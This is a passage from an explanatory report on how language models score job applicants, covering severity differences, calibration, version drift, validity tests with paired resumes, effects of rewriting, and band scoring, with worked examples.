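| Carla | 76 | 66 |
| Dmitri | 68 | 58 |
| Elin | 61 | 51 |
| Number below the cutoff | 2 | 4 |

Model B rejects twice as many candidates as the other model, although both rank them in the same order. The correlation between their scores is 1, because the calculation subtracts each model's average and so removes the 10-point difference. A rank correlation doesn't reflect the difference either, since it uses only the order. A vendor that reports a high correlation with recruiters' scores therefore hasn't shown that its cutoff is in the right place.

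*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) defines severity with a standard tool from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. It compares the probabilities of two neighboring ratings, such as a 3 and a 4:

log (probability of the higher rating ÷ probability of the lower) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

One more unit of severity divides every candidate's odds of the higher rating by about 2.7. A candidate who was equally likely to get a 3 or a 4 would then get the 4 27% of the time. The equation assumes that a rater is equally severe with every candidate, which isn't always true of language models.

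### Severity in hiring models

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models scored the same CVs, fifty for each of ten jobs, from 1 to 10. The models ranked the candidates in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, but GPT-4o-mini's average score was 4.40 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's was 2.42. Noise can't explain this gap, because each model's repeated scores for a CV typically varied by less than half a point. The prompt described each band of the scale, but this evidently didn't give the models a common standard.

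The 0.92 is probably higher than many employers would see. Half of the CVs for each job were close matches by text similarity and the other half came from a weaker tier, which made much of the ranking easy. Models might agree less about applicants who all meet the requirements.

Pass rates can differ even more than average scores. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models for a yes-or-no decision on the same 48,048 pairings of a profile and a job posting. The share of yes answers ranged from 13% to 91%. The 13% came from GPT-oss-120b and is doubtful, because that model's rate was 45% on similar profiles in the paper's gender experiment. Without that model, the lowest rate is 25%, for Claude 3 Haiku.

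Models from the same company also differed, and newer ones weren't consistently more lenient. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 91% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 48% for GPT-4o-mini, then rose to 78% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 25% for Claude 3 Haiku to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With 200 such applicants, moving from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini would raise the number of phone screens from 96 to 156. However, the prompt gave only the employer, job title, location and date of each posting, so the models had to infer the requirements. A full job description might narrow the differences.

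The same cutoff can also mean different things for different models. In their comparison of six decision interfaces, Roy and colleagues had four models score each resume from 0 to 100 and, separately, decide whether to shortlist it. They then looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own decisions.

| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
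| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shortlisted resumes that the cutoff passes and the share of rejected resumes that it fails. MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra generally shortlist resumes that they score at 60, while the other two models generally reject them. An employer that switched from Nemotron to GPT-OSS and kept a cutoff of 56 would probably pass many resumes that GPT-OSS would reject if asked directly.

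Each cutoff relates a model's scores to that same model's decisions, so the cutoffs don't show which model is strictest. A model that is lenient in both its scores and its decisions could have the same best cutoff as one that is strict in both. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, even the best cutoff reproduced the decisions poorly.

### Disagreement about who is better

Xu and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3, rate each of 1,655 Japanese resumes as high or low quality. The models split on 39% of the resumes. Because only two ratings were possible, each split was two against one, so two models disagreed on 26% of resumes on average.

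Some of these splits probably arose because some models rate more leniently than others. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average ratings for content, structure and language, and a lenient model will approve some resumes that a strict one rejects even if both rank them identically. The published figures don't show how many of the splits arose this way.

For its nine models, *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52:

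alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one rater is harsher than another. For example, GPT-5.4-pro always gave "Leaning No Hire" to the answers about tough feedback and conflict, while GPT-5.4-mini always gave them "Leaning Hire".

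To find out whether the models also ordered the answers differently, the audit compared their rankings.

| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, senior job | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, mid-level job | 0.25 |

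The rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro agreed less closely than those from Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies. Models from the same company therefore don't always produce similar rankings, though those from the two Gemini models agreed closely, as did those from the two Claude models.

The audit ranked ten answers to ten different questions, not candidates, so it didn't directly test its conclusion that changing the model version can reshuffle candidates. With so few items, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. GPT-5.4's average ratings were also close together, so small differences determined its ranking. For candidates competing for the same job, the 0.92 that Pagan and colleagues found is better evidence, even if it is somewhat high.

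### Severity and updates in essay scoring

The most thorough measurements of severity come from Sunkavalli's study of twelve models that scored Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a model by correlation would not have seen the gap.

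Trained human raters differ much less in severity than models do. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of eleven models spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models will span a wider range than two people, but after allowing for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions, the models' order from lenient to severe changed little on the Portuguese essays but considerably on the English ones. An employer that edits its prompt should therefore measure severity again.

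A new version of a model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

| Update | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so an employer can't predict the direction of the next change from the last one. Employers can't always stay with an old version, since the provider may withdraw it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during the study. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and differences in how the platform runs each version may account for part of the shifts.

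An update can also change the ranking. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals, then compared the top 30% under each version. The update replaced 37% of the proposals in Qwen's top 30%, 39% in Gemma's and 59% in Mistral's. Some of this change is noise, because the models sampled their scores at a temperature of 0.6. Gemma's average score hardly changed, so an employer that monitored only average scores would miss a change like this.

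The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone reading a few of them would probably not have noticed the problem. On a set of code reviews, the same version's scores still separated good work from bad. An update can therefore ruin a model's scores on one task but not another, which is a reason to test each new version on resumes rather than rely on a general benchmark.

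### Calibration on human-scored resumes

Calibration adjusts a model's scores to match the level of human scores on a fixed set of examples, called anchors. An employer that screens backend engineers could do it as follows.

1. Choose 30 to 100 old resumes for that kind of job, from clearly weak to clearly strong, and save them with the job description.
2. Have at least two recruiters score each resume on the model's scale without seeing the model's scores, then average the recruiters' scores.
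3. Run the model on the same files, with the same prompt, settings and text extraction as for real applicants.
4. For each resume, subtract the recruiters' score from the model's. The average difference is the model's offset.
5. Subtract the offset from every new applicant's score, or move the cutoff by the same amount.
6. Check the result on other resumes that recruiters have scored.

If the recruiters' average is 68 and the model's is 58, the offset is −10. The employer can then add 10 points to every score or lower the cutoff from 70 to 60.

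Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays, in an analysis that was not part of the registered plan. The typical error, averaged over the twelve models, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

More anchors help so little because they make the offset more precise but can't reduce the error that remains after a perfect correction for severity. As a rough calculation, if a model's scores still miss the human scores by about 159 points after that correction, an offset estimated from *n* anchors has a typical error of 159 ÷ √*n*, which is 50 points for 10 anchors, 29 for 30 and 16 for 100. Combining each of these with the 159 (the square root of the sum of squares) gives 167, 162 and 160, the same as the measured errors.

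Calibration made a much larger difference to pass-or-fail decisions. With a passing score of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. It still misclassified 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make these decisions without human review.

### What calibration leaves behind

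An offset corrects only a constant difference between models. In the next example, Model C gives the same five scores as Model B, but to different candidates.

| Candidate | Recruiters | Model C | Model C, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 92 | 69 | 79 |
| Bruno | 79 | 58 | 68 |
| Carla | 76 | 82 | 92 |
| Dmitri | 68 | 51 | 61 |
| Elin | 61 | 66 | 76 |
| Average | 75.2 | 65.2 | 75.2 |

After calibration, the averages match and three people pass the cutoff of 70, the same number as with the recruiters' scores, but Elin passes instead of Bruno. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores cannot put Bruno back above Elin. Zhang and Yang found that, for the version changes in their study, a single conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

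A constant offset is also too simple if a model's severity depends on the candidate's quality. If a model scores weak resumes 4 points too low and strong ones 16 points too low, adding 10 leaves the weak ones 6 points too high and the strong ones 6 points too low. Sunkavalli found this pattern clearly in two of the four English essay sets, no such pattern in another and the reverse in the last. A partial solution is to match the spread of the scores as well as their average:

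calibrated score = recruiters' average + (recruiters' standard deviation ÷ model's standard deviation) × (model's score − model's average)

This reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays to 154 points, compared with 160 for the simple offset, but the difference is too small to show that this method is better. A more flexible method that matched the two score distributions point by point did worse, with an error of 178, because it overfitted the anchors.

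An offset measured for one job may be wrong for another. Some models' severity changed considerably between the Portuguese and English essays, and asking for one overall score instead of five sub-ratings also changed it. Roy and colleagues likewise advise employers to calibrate for each job profile.

An employer could also put scored example resumes in the prompt, as Xu and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. This can change the model's judgment of each candidate, not just the final number. Their ratings came from another model, but an employer could use its own recruiters' ratings.

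### A 20-resume check after each update

If applicants' average score drops, the model may have become stricter or the applicants may be weaker. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, explains how to distinguish these causes by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of anchor items. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the scoring system. In Li's tests on chatbot responses, this method detected an unannounced change of model in all 60 runs.

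Sunkavalli's version of the check is simpler and needs no new human scores. For resumes, it would work like this.

1. Score 20 saved resumes three times each with the current version, and store each resume's average.
2. After an update, score the same 20 resumes in the same way.
3. Subtract each resume's old average from its new one.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 20 differences divided by √20.
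5. If the result is above 2.09 or below −2.09, treat the shift as real and recalibrate before using the new scores.

Suppose the scores fall by 6 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 7. The standard error is 7 ÷ √20 = 1.57. Dividing the average change by the standard error gives −3.8, so the check raises an alarm. With the same standard deviation, an average fall of less than about 3.3 points would not raise one.

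With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's check had at least an 86% chance of detecting a version shift for four of the five shifts. When the version had not changed, it raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. The fifth shift, the smallest at 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. An employer should therefore choose the number of resumes according to the smallest shift that would matter at its cutoff. Recalibrating after an alarm doesn't require new human scores, since the recruiters' ratings of the anchor resumes still apply.

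Checking too often causes false alarms. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. A company that checks daily needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated testing, such as Li's.

The 20-resume check measures only the average score, so it could miss an update that reorders candidates or bunches their scores together. Zhang and Yang propose a larger check that uses about 200 model calls to answer three questions in order.

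| Question about the anchor scores | If yes |
|---|---|
| Do most items now get the same score? | Don't use the new version |
| Has the order changed by more than it does between two runs of the old version? | Score everything again |
| Has only the average moved? | Calibrate |

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of models. Nobody has tested it on resumes.

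If the model is updated while a job is open, people who applied on Monday may have scores from the old version and people who applied on Friday from the new one. Calibrating each version separately removes a constant difference between the two sets of scores. If the ranking has changed too, the employer has to rescore everyone with one version. That treats applicants alike, but it doesn't show which version ranks them better.

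## Whether scores separate stronger from weaker candidates

To learn which version of a model ranks applicants better, an employer needs candidates whose correct order it already knows. Hiring records rarely provide this, because they don't show how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and recruiters' past choices contain errors and biases. Researchers therefore write pairs of resumes, making one deliberately better than the other.

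### Pairs with a known answer

For the backend job, the method that Castleman and colleagues use would produce test resumes as follows.

1. A language model splits the job description into required and preferred qualifications.
2. It writes a base resume that meets every requirement and has none of the preferred extras.
3. For a weaker candidate, it removes one to three randomly chosen requirements, such as SQL.
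4. For a stronger candidate, it adds one to three preferred qualifications, such as Docker.
5. For an equal candidate, it copies the base resume, rewords it, and gives the two copies different names or other demographic details.

In an unequal pair, the better resume has every relevant qualification of the other and at least one more, so the right answer doesn't depend on how much each skill is worth. But many real choices involve trade-offs, which this method can't test. For example, if Bruno knows Docker but not Redis, and Elin knows Redis but not Docker, neither resume has all the qualifications of the other.

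Castleman and colleagues took 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology companies, and had both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write resumes, in case a model favors its own writing. Nine models then compared 6,809 pairs. For each pair, a model could choose a candidate or decline to choose. The paper defines two measures:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chose the stronger candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

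discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model declined to choose ÷ all equal pairs

Psychologists usually use "criterion validity" to mean how well a test score predicts an outcome such as job performance. Here it means only that the model detected a difference in qualifications and chose the better-qualified candidate.

People also find the "known" answer less obvious than the method suggests. Roy and colleagues built similar resumes and showed 15 experts pairs that differed by one qualification, with the change highlighted. Of the experts' 186 judgments, 79.6% agreed with the intended order. In the rest, the expert saw no difference or preferred the supposedly weaker resume. An expert would therefore not always avoid the mistake a model makes when it misses a single qualification.

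### Choosing the stronger of two resumes

The table shows how often each model chose the stronger candidate. The lower figure in each range is for resumes that Claude wrote, and the higher is for resumes that Gemini wrote.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
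| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Most of the models could tell apart candidates who differed by three qualifications. The first column matters more for a competitive job, where many applicants differ only slightly. In that column, even the best model failed to tell apart about one pair in ten.

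These models came out between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The larger and newer ones generally did better, so today's best models would probably do better than any in the table. An employer that screens thousands of resumes with a small, cheap model may still get results like those in the lower half of the table.

Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on the closest pairs, but it rarely chose the weaker candidate. In 94% of its errors it chose neither candidate, and the median across the nine models was 93%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

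The results for software engineering jobs make the difference clearer. The "weaker chosen" column is 100% minus the first two columns, so rounding can shift it by a percentage point.

| Model | Stronger chosen | Declined to choose | Weaker chosen | Equal pairs: declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
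| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |

The two Llama models had nearly the same accuracy, but the smaller one chose the weaker candidate seven times as often. Castleman and colleagues argue that declining to choose is the safer error, because it takes some of a recruiter's time but doesn't deny a qualified person the job.

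That holds only if a recruiter reads both resumes. If the software orders tied candidates by application date, as Greenhouse does within a category, the weaker candidate will come first in about half of the ties. Llama 3.3 70B would then get 72 + 13 = 85% of the pairs right, and Llama 3.1 8B would get 80%.

### Choosing a winner when there is none

Gemma 3 12B found the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs, but it also chose a winner in 63% of equal ones. Some models justified such choices with reasons that weren't true, such as "better formatting" for a resume formatted much like the other. (The copies also differed in demographic details, so bias may explain some of the choices.)

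Accuracy on equal pairs means little without accuracy on unequal pairs, and vice versa. For example, a model that always declined to choose would score 100% on equal pairs. Suppose a model chooses a winner only when the difference between two candidates seems to exceed some threshold. Lowering the threshold would help it detect small differences, but would also make it more likely to choose a winner between equal candidates.

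The wording of the prompt can change this threshold. When the researchers reworded their prompt by hand, Gemma's accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%, while its accuracy on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. Its ability to tell resumes apart may not have changed. GPT-5 was much steadier, with 94% accuracy on unequal pairs under all three versions of the prompt. An employer that tests a prompt only on unequal pairs could pick the wording that produces the most false differences between equal candidates.

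### Real resumes and debatable errors

Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with real resumes from a Reddit forum. They first added any missing requirements, then removed or added qualifications as before. Accuracy on unequal pairs for software engineers fell by 9 percentage points on average, mainly because the models declined to choose more often. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at about 90%. For nurse practitioners, with resumes written by language models, accuracy was 6 points lower than for software engineers.

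Accuracy also seemed to depend on where a qualification appeared. The models chose correctly in 83% of cases when the change was in the body of the resume and in 66% when it was only in the opening summary, though the second figure is based on just 28 pairs.

Some of the recorded errors are debatable. In one pair, the stronger candidate's summary claimed "technical curiosity and passion" for new internet technologies, and six of nine models declined to choose. Many recruiters would also give no credit for a claim of passion. In another pair, the requirement was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models declined to choose. The candidate without a degree could meet the requirement through work. If many of the recorded errors are like these, the models are somewhat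 better than the table suggests.

### Scoring one resume at a time

Many screens score each resume separately, so the model can't notice what a resume is missing by comparing it with another. Roy and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer, orthopedic surgeon and school principal. GPT-5.6 wrote a base resume for each job.

The study used three requirements and three extras for each job. Removing one, two or three of the requirements from the base resume gives seven variants, and adding one, two or three of the extras gives seven more. With the base resume, that makes 15 resumes per job and 210 in total. Four models with public weights judged each resume 20 times at temperature 0.

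The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgment fell, as it should have, after the researchers removed requirements.

| Model | Requirements removed | Pass or fail | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
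| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 3 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

The 0–100 score was usually the most sensitive and pass or fail the least. The one exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a single requirement removed, where the grade did better than the score by two jobs. The most worrying pass-or-fail results came from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which in 12 of the 14 jobs shortlisted candidates at least as often after they had lost three requirements as before.

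Part of the 0–100 score's advantage comes from how the researchers counted successes. A fall in the average of 20 scores from 72.0 to 71.9 counts as a success, although a fall that small is useless to a recruiter. A pass-or-fail average can change only if at least one of the 20 decisions changes. The average of a noisy score would also fall by chance in about half of the jobs, even if the model ignored the missing requirement.

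Adding preferred qualifications barely changed pass-or-fail decisions, which is reasonable because the base resume already met every requirement. The 0–100 score, however, should rise with each addition. After three additions, it rose in all 14 jobs for three of the models, but in only 9 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, not much better than chance.

For the backend job, MiniMax-M3's scores separated stronger from weaker resumes even though its pass-or-fail decisions did not. Its average score was 81.2 for the resume with three extras, 72.0 for the base resume, and 59.5 for the one without REST APIs, SQL or testing. When asked to pass or fail each resume, it shortlisted all three versions every time. An employer using a score cutoff of 65 would have turned down the candidate who lacked the main skills for the job.

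All four models missed some removed requirements even on a checklist, which seems like the easiest task because the model only has to report whether the resume contains evidence of each skill. They reliably noticed skills that the researchers had added, but the share of removed requirements they caught ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

One plausible reason is that models fill gaps from context. Someone who has built backend software for three years has probably written SQL, so a model may mark the skill "Found" even when no line supports it. This error is the reverse of a false zero and helps the weaker candidate. An employer can catch it by having the model quote the line that supports each "Found".

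In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, the size of the drop also depended on which requirement was missing. An employer that considers SQL and testing equally necessary can't assume that lacking either one lowers the score by the same amount.

### How large a gap a recruiter needs

Whether a difference in average scores is useful depends on the noise:

score separation = difference between two candidates' stable scores ÷ standard deviation of the error

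MiniMax-M3's score for the backend resume fell by 12.5 points when three requirements were missing, or about 4.2 points per requirement. The table shows how often the complete resume would score higher than the incomplete one if the error had a standard deviation of 6 points, as in Dmitri's case.

| Requirements missing | Gap in points | Separation, one run | One run each | Average of 4 runs | Average of 20 runs |
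|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.2 | 0.7 | 69% | 84% | 99% |
| Three | 12.5 | 2.1 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |

With one run per resume, a candidate without SQL would outscore an otherwise identical candidate 31% of the time. Averaging 20 runs would nearly eliminate this error. Roy and colleagues averaged 20 runs in their sensitivity test, so an employer that scores each resume once should expect weaker separation than they found. How much weaker depends on the model's actual noise, which may be well below 6 points at temperature 0.

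### The same facts in other words

Applicants differ in how they write as well as in their qualifications, and differences in writing can make differences in qualifications harder to detect. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified people for each of 17 occupations. Besides adding extraction errors to each resume, the researchers rewrote it in three other ways without changing the facts, and automatically checked the results for lost or invented qualifications. The models scored each resume separately, and the researchers then compared the scores.

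Llama 3.1 8B did best at giving the stronger candidate the higher score, doing so in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its comparisons came out differently after the rewriting. Across the six models, between 28.5% and 45.6% changed.

A changed result isn't always an error, since rewriting can also correct a comparison that was wrong before. When two candidates are equally good, a tiny change in either score can reverse their order. But such pairs can't explain the whole effect, because only 3 of the 15 possible pairs among six candidates are of people from the same level. Even if all 3 had changed, they would account for only about 20% of comparisons.

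Of the types of rewriting, garbled text changed the most comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B, followed by AI-polished prose (40.4%), paragraphs in place of bullet points (38.0%) and repetitive padding (25.2%). With keyword matching, only 4% to 5% of comparisons changed, partly because the rewriting kept most of the keywords. This steadiness was of little use, because keyword matching gave the stronger candidate the higher score in fewer than half of the pairs.

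These percentages probably overstate the problem for better models. All six were small open models from 2024, and the paper doesn't report how often comparisons changed when a model scored the same text again. Castleman and colleagues also reworded one copy in their equal pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose neither in 99% of the software engineer pairs. A strong model can therefore be unaffected by differences in wording, at least when it compares both resumes together and can rate them equal.

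### Cover letters written by AI

Barth (2026) reports on a survey of 998 hiring leaders in which 92% of recruiting leaders called AI-generated resumes commonplace. One of the two companies behind the survey sells pre-employment tests, so it stands to gain if employers lose faith in resumes.

Pagan and colleagues measured how AI-written cover letters change the score gap between better and worse matches. For each job, they call the 25 close matches high-fit candidates and the 25 weaker ones moderate-fit. Eleven models wrote a letter for every candidate, and the nine scoring models rated the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows the gap divided by the typical variation between repeated scores.

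| Material scored | High-fit average | Moderate-fit average | Gap | Variation between runs | Gap ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | 4.20 | 1.95 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 9.0 |
| Cover letter | 6.05 | 4.16 | 1.89 | 0.34 | 5.6 |
| CV and cover letter | 4.83 | 2.71 | 2.12 | 0.29 | 7.3 |

The letters raised everyone's scores but raised the weaker group's more, which narrowed the gap between the groups. They also made the scores noisier. Most of the gap returned when the CV was included, so an employer that collects letters should not score them on their own. It should also avoid mixing letter scores with CV scores, because moderate-fit candidates averaged about the same on their letters as high-fit candidates did on their CVs.

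The content of the letters may help explain why the gap narrowed. Letters for high-fit candidates were slightly closer to the CV than to the job advertisement, while those for moderate-fit candidates were closer to the advertisement. When the CV contained less relevant material, the writing model borrowed more from the advertisement. The scoring models rewarded similarity to the advertisement more than any of the other 18 measured features of the letters, such as length and readability.

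The model that wrote the candidates' letters also affected who ranked in the top half. In the most extreme pairing, all the stronger candidates had letters from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a laptop, and all the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. The stronger candidates were the 25 whom the scoring model had ranked highest by CV. About 2 of them fell out of the top half because of this mismatch, in addition to another 2 who would have fallen out even if the same model had written everyone's letters. Most pairings had a smaller effect.

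Human employers face the same loss of information. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which Pagan and colleagues cite, estimates from Freelancer.com data that AI-written applications cause employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

### Resumes rewritten for the job

Candidates can also have AI rewrite their resumes. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated this with real resumes and job postings that predated ChatGPT. Three open models rewrote the resumes to suit postings in eight occupations. After one rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had lost their places.

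Shuffling 20 candidates at random would displace 75% of the top five on average, so a loss of more than half is closer to a random order than to an unchanged one. Accuracy may not have fallen, though, because nobody knows whether the original top five were the best candidates.

The study ranked candidates by text similarity, not by a model's ratings. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a program converts the resume and the job description into two long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

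A high similarity score means little by itself. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) reports that further training of the program behind the scores raised the share of candidates scoring at least 60 from 6.2% to 95.0%. The candidates came from the same pool, and only the scoring had changed.

In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the scoring models' ratings of the CVs put about 90% of candidates in the same half as text similarity did. But sorting candidates into halves is much easier than picking five out of 20. If a model rates CVs on evidence, it might also score borrowed phrases lower, so the displacement could be smaller under model ratings. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with ratings.

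Pappalardo checked every rewritten sentence and flagged 37% to 74% as unsupported by the original resume. Removing or replacing that content undid nearly all of the apparent gain in match and made the resumes less alike, but more than a third of the original top five stayed displaced. An employer that verified every claim would therefore remove most of the inflation but not recover the original ranking.

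Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets Are Better than One*, propose that the employer use its own model to rewrite each resume and consider the new version together with the original. If Asha submits a plain resume and Dmitri an AI-polished one, the model rewrites both, so Asha no longer loses out for not using a writing tool. But if these rewrites contain as many unsupported sentences as Pappalardo found, the employer could credit Asha with skills that its own model made up.

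## Stratified scoring and other ways to separate candidates

When a language model gives most applicants nearly the same score, an employer can treat them as tied and choose on other evidence, or try to get finer distinctions from the model. "Stratified scoring" has no settled meaning in research on language-model judges, but two methods fit the name.

- Band scoring puts each candidate in one of a few ordered bands with written criteria, then ranks people within each band.
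- Within-group comparison compares scores only among candidates who share a job, a level of seniority or a type of interview question.

No published study appears to have tested either method on job candidates scored by a language model, although Workday's grades and Greenhouse's match categories are a type of band. Support for both methods therefore comes from reasoning about how they work and from research into related problems.

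### Band scoring with ten candidates

For the backend job, band scoring could work as follows.

1. Before reading any applications, the employer writes the criteria. Band A requires evidence of REST APIs, SQL and testing, plus Docker or Redis. Band B requires only the three main skills. Band C is for anyone who lacks at least one of them.
2. The model marks each skill as found, missing or unclear, and quotes the line that supports each "found".
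3. A recruiter checks the unclear cases, and a fixed rule assigns the bands.
4. The model scores the depth of each person's backend experience from 0 to 100, and the software ranks people within their band by that score.
5. Scores too close to tell apart count as ties. A recruiter breaks the ties that matter with other evidence, such as a short call.

Suppose ten people apply and the employer can interview five. The table gives invented results, with a single overall score for comparison.

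| Candidate | Overall score | Main skills found (of 3) | Extras found (of 2) | Band | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80 | 3 | 2 | A | 84 |
| Bruno | 80 | 3 | 1 | A | 71 |
| Dmitri | 75 | 3 | 1 | A | 69 |
| Carla | 80 | 3 | 0 | B | 90 |
| Farid | 80 | 3 | 0 | B | 74 |
| Grace | 80 | 3 | 0 | B | 72 |
| Ines | 80 | 3 | 0 | B | 57 |
| Elin | 85 | 2 | 2 | C | 88 |
| Hugo | 75 | 2 | 1 | C | 77 |
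| Jonas | 70 | 1 | 0 | C | 50 |

By overall score, Elin gets the first interview and six people who scored 80 are tied for the other four. With band scoring, Asha, Bruno and Dmitri get the first three interviews and Carla gets the fourth. If scores less than 14 points apart count as ties, Farid and Grace are tied for the last place, so the recruiter has to call two people instead of choosing among six.

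Elin drops from first place to band C because the model found no SQL on her resume. Someone should check her original file before rejecting her, since the PDF converter may have lost the line.

Dmitri's rise is harder to defend. He ranks above Carla because he mentions Docker, although her depth score is 21 points higher. If the employer interviewed three candidates instead of five, she would miss out. The criterion that separates two bands always outweighs the scores within them, which makes sense for a requirement but not for a skill the job lists as a plus. The employer would do better to base the bands only on requirements and count optional skills in the score.

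The bands also depend on the accuracy of the checklist. The weakest model that Roy and colleagues tested missed about three quarters of removed requirements, so it could put most people without SQL in a band meant for people who have it.

### Comparing candidates only within a group

Within-group comparison is a simpler procedure.

1. Choose the groups before scoring anyone, for example one for each job and level.
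2. Use the same prompt and model version for everyone in a group.
3. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Set a separate cutoff or number of interviews for each group.

Suppose applicants for a junior job average 55 with a standard deviation of 5, and applicants for a senior job average 72 with a standard deviation of 8. A junior applicant with a 62 is 1.4 standard deviations above average, while a senior applicant with a 74 is only 0.25 above. The junior applicant has the lower score but stands out more within their own applicant pool.

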